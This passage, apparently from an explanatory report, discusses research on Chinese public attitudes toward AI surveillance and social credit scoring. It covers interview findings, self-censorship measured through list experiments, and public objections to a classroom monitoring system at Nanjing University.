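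Chinese people also seem more relaxed about AI surveillance than people in Western countries. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compares opinions of traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States. Participants overall found AI surveillance riskier and less acceptable than conventional surveillance, but the difference was smaller in China. Systems that publicly shamed offenders were the least acceptable in all three regions.

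### The reasons people give

For her book *Living with Digital Surveillance in China*, Ariane Ollier-Malaterre interviewed 58 people, mostly Chinese citizens. According to Trauth-Goik's *Book Review* (2023), many described their compatriots as rule-breakers who needed supervision, the government as a protective parent and technology as a cure for dishonesty. Many also understood privacy as hiding something shameful from people who might judge them. On that view, it is worse for a parent or boss to read your messages than for a distant government office to read them, which fits Xu's finding.

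The same people became uneasy when Ollier-Malaterre asked how they felt about being watched themselves. She sums up their attitude as "surveillance is good for China; however, I don't like it". Some played the surveillance down, some said it was meant for others, and many said they had no choice. A government could easily mistake this resignation for consent, and a survey with an "approve" option would record it as approval.

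The interviewees had little sympathy for people on blacklists. One said, "People with bad credit scores are criminals." In his own research with Liu, Trauth-Goik found that people judged a blacklisted person less harshly if they knew him, because they could explain how he had ended up on the list. Someone wrongly flagged by a model would probably get sympathy from his friends but not from the public.

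Half the interviews were in English, so the participants were hardly typical, and some were foreigners. Trauth-Goik also objects that some questions repeated foreign myths, such as the idea that buying alcohol lowers a person's score.

### Whether respondents hide their views

The main objection to all this research is that people in China may be afraid to criticise the government to a stranger. Kostka acknowledged that the setting might have raised approval, but she pointed out that half her respondents approved strongly and that her interviews confirmed the result. The interviews are weak support because someone who is careful in an anonymous survey will probably also be careful face to face.

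Chinese respondents do express strong objections on some subjects. The Star's *Survey* (2021) describes a poll by a state media outlet in which 87 per cent of 1,515 people opposed facial recognition in commercial areas. However, criticising shops is safer than criticising the police.

A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers. Suppose 1,000 people see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with, and the average is 1.8. Another 1,000 see the same three plus "I support my city's credit score", and their average is 2.4. The difference of 0.6 means that about 60 per cent support the score, though nobody can tell which people do. If 80 per cent say yes when asked directly, about 20 percentage points of that may reflect caution rather than support.

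Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, used this method to measure support for the Chinese regime and found self-censorship of 16 to 22 percentage points. If people were equally cautious about social credit, Kostka's 80 per cent would fall to between 58 and 64 per cent, still a majority. This is only an illustration, because their study did not cover social credit, which people may find a less dangerous subject than the regime itself.

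Self-censorship casts more doubt on the findings about who approves. Robinson and Tannenberg found it most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Wealthy and urban respondents were also among the strongest supporters in Kostka's survey, so caution may explain part of their stated support.

Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) show in *The shadow of social desirability bias* that such comparisons can mislead. When they asked directly, people in China who benefited from wider social welfare seemed to trust local officials more, but when they used a list experiment, the link disappeared or even reversed. They also note that researchers disagree about how far fear explains the high trust that surveys find in China.

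Experiments like the one with 750 students are less vulnerable to people overstating their support, because if everyone does so by the same amount, the difference between the groups stays the same. But reading about a citizen punished for criticism might itself make a student more careful, in which case the true fall in support was larger than 12 per cent. Guo and Kostka found a hint of such caution, since information reduced support much more when they asked about hypothetical situations than about real ones. They suggest that people may have hidden their views of real policies, or may have persuaded themselves to accept what they already live with.

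### Objections at Nanjing University

In November 2026, a screenshot from a lecture hall at Nanjing University spread online. It showed that 95 of the 159 expected students were present, 70 had come late, and 92.63 per cent had their heads up. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), the university had reportedly installed the monitoring system that summer, at a cost of 31 million yuan, to assess teaching and student engagement in 113 rooms. The system can reportedly detect faces, track posture and flag "sensitive words" in class discussions.

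The blogger Ye Kefei called the heads-up rate an absurd measure of attention, because a student looking down may be reading the textbook and one looking up may be daydreaming. He also expected students to perform for the cameras, much as residents can game a score. Another writer agreed that attendance and teaching needed to improve but said the university should have obtained consent from staff and students.

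China Digital Times, which archives critical and censored writing, collected three such articles. They show that some people in China object publicly to AI monitoring even when its stated purpose is as ordinary as better teaching. The articles aren't a representative sample of opinion, because people who were content with the cameras had little reason to write, and censorship may have skewed which writing survived, as with the Weibo posts about Henan.
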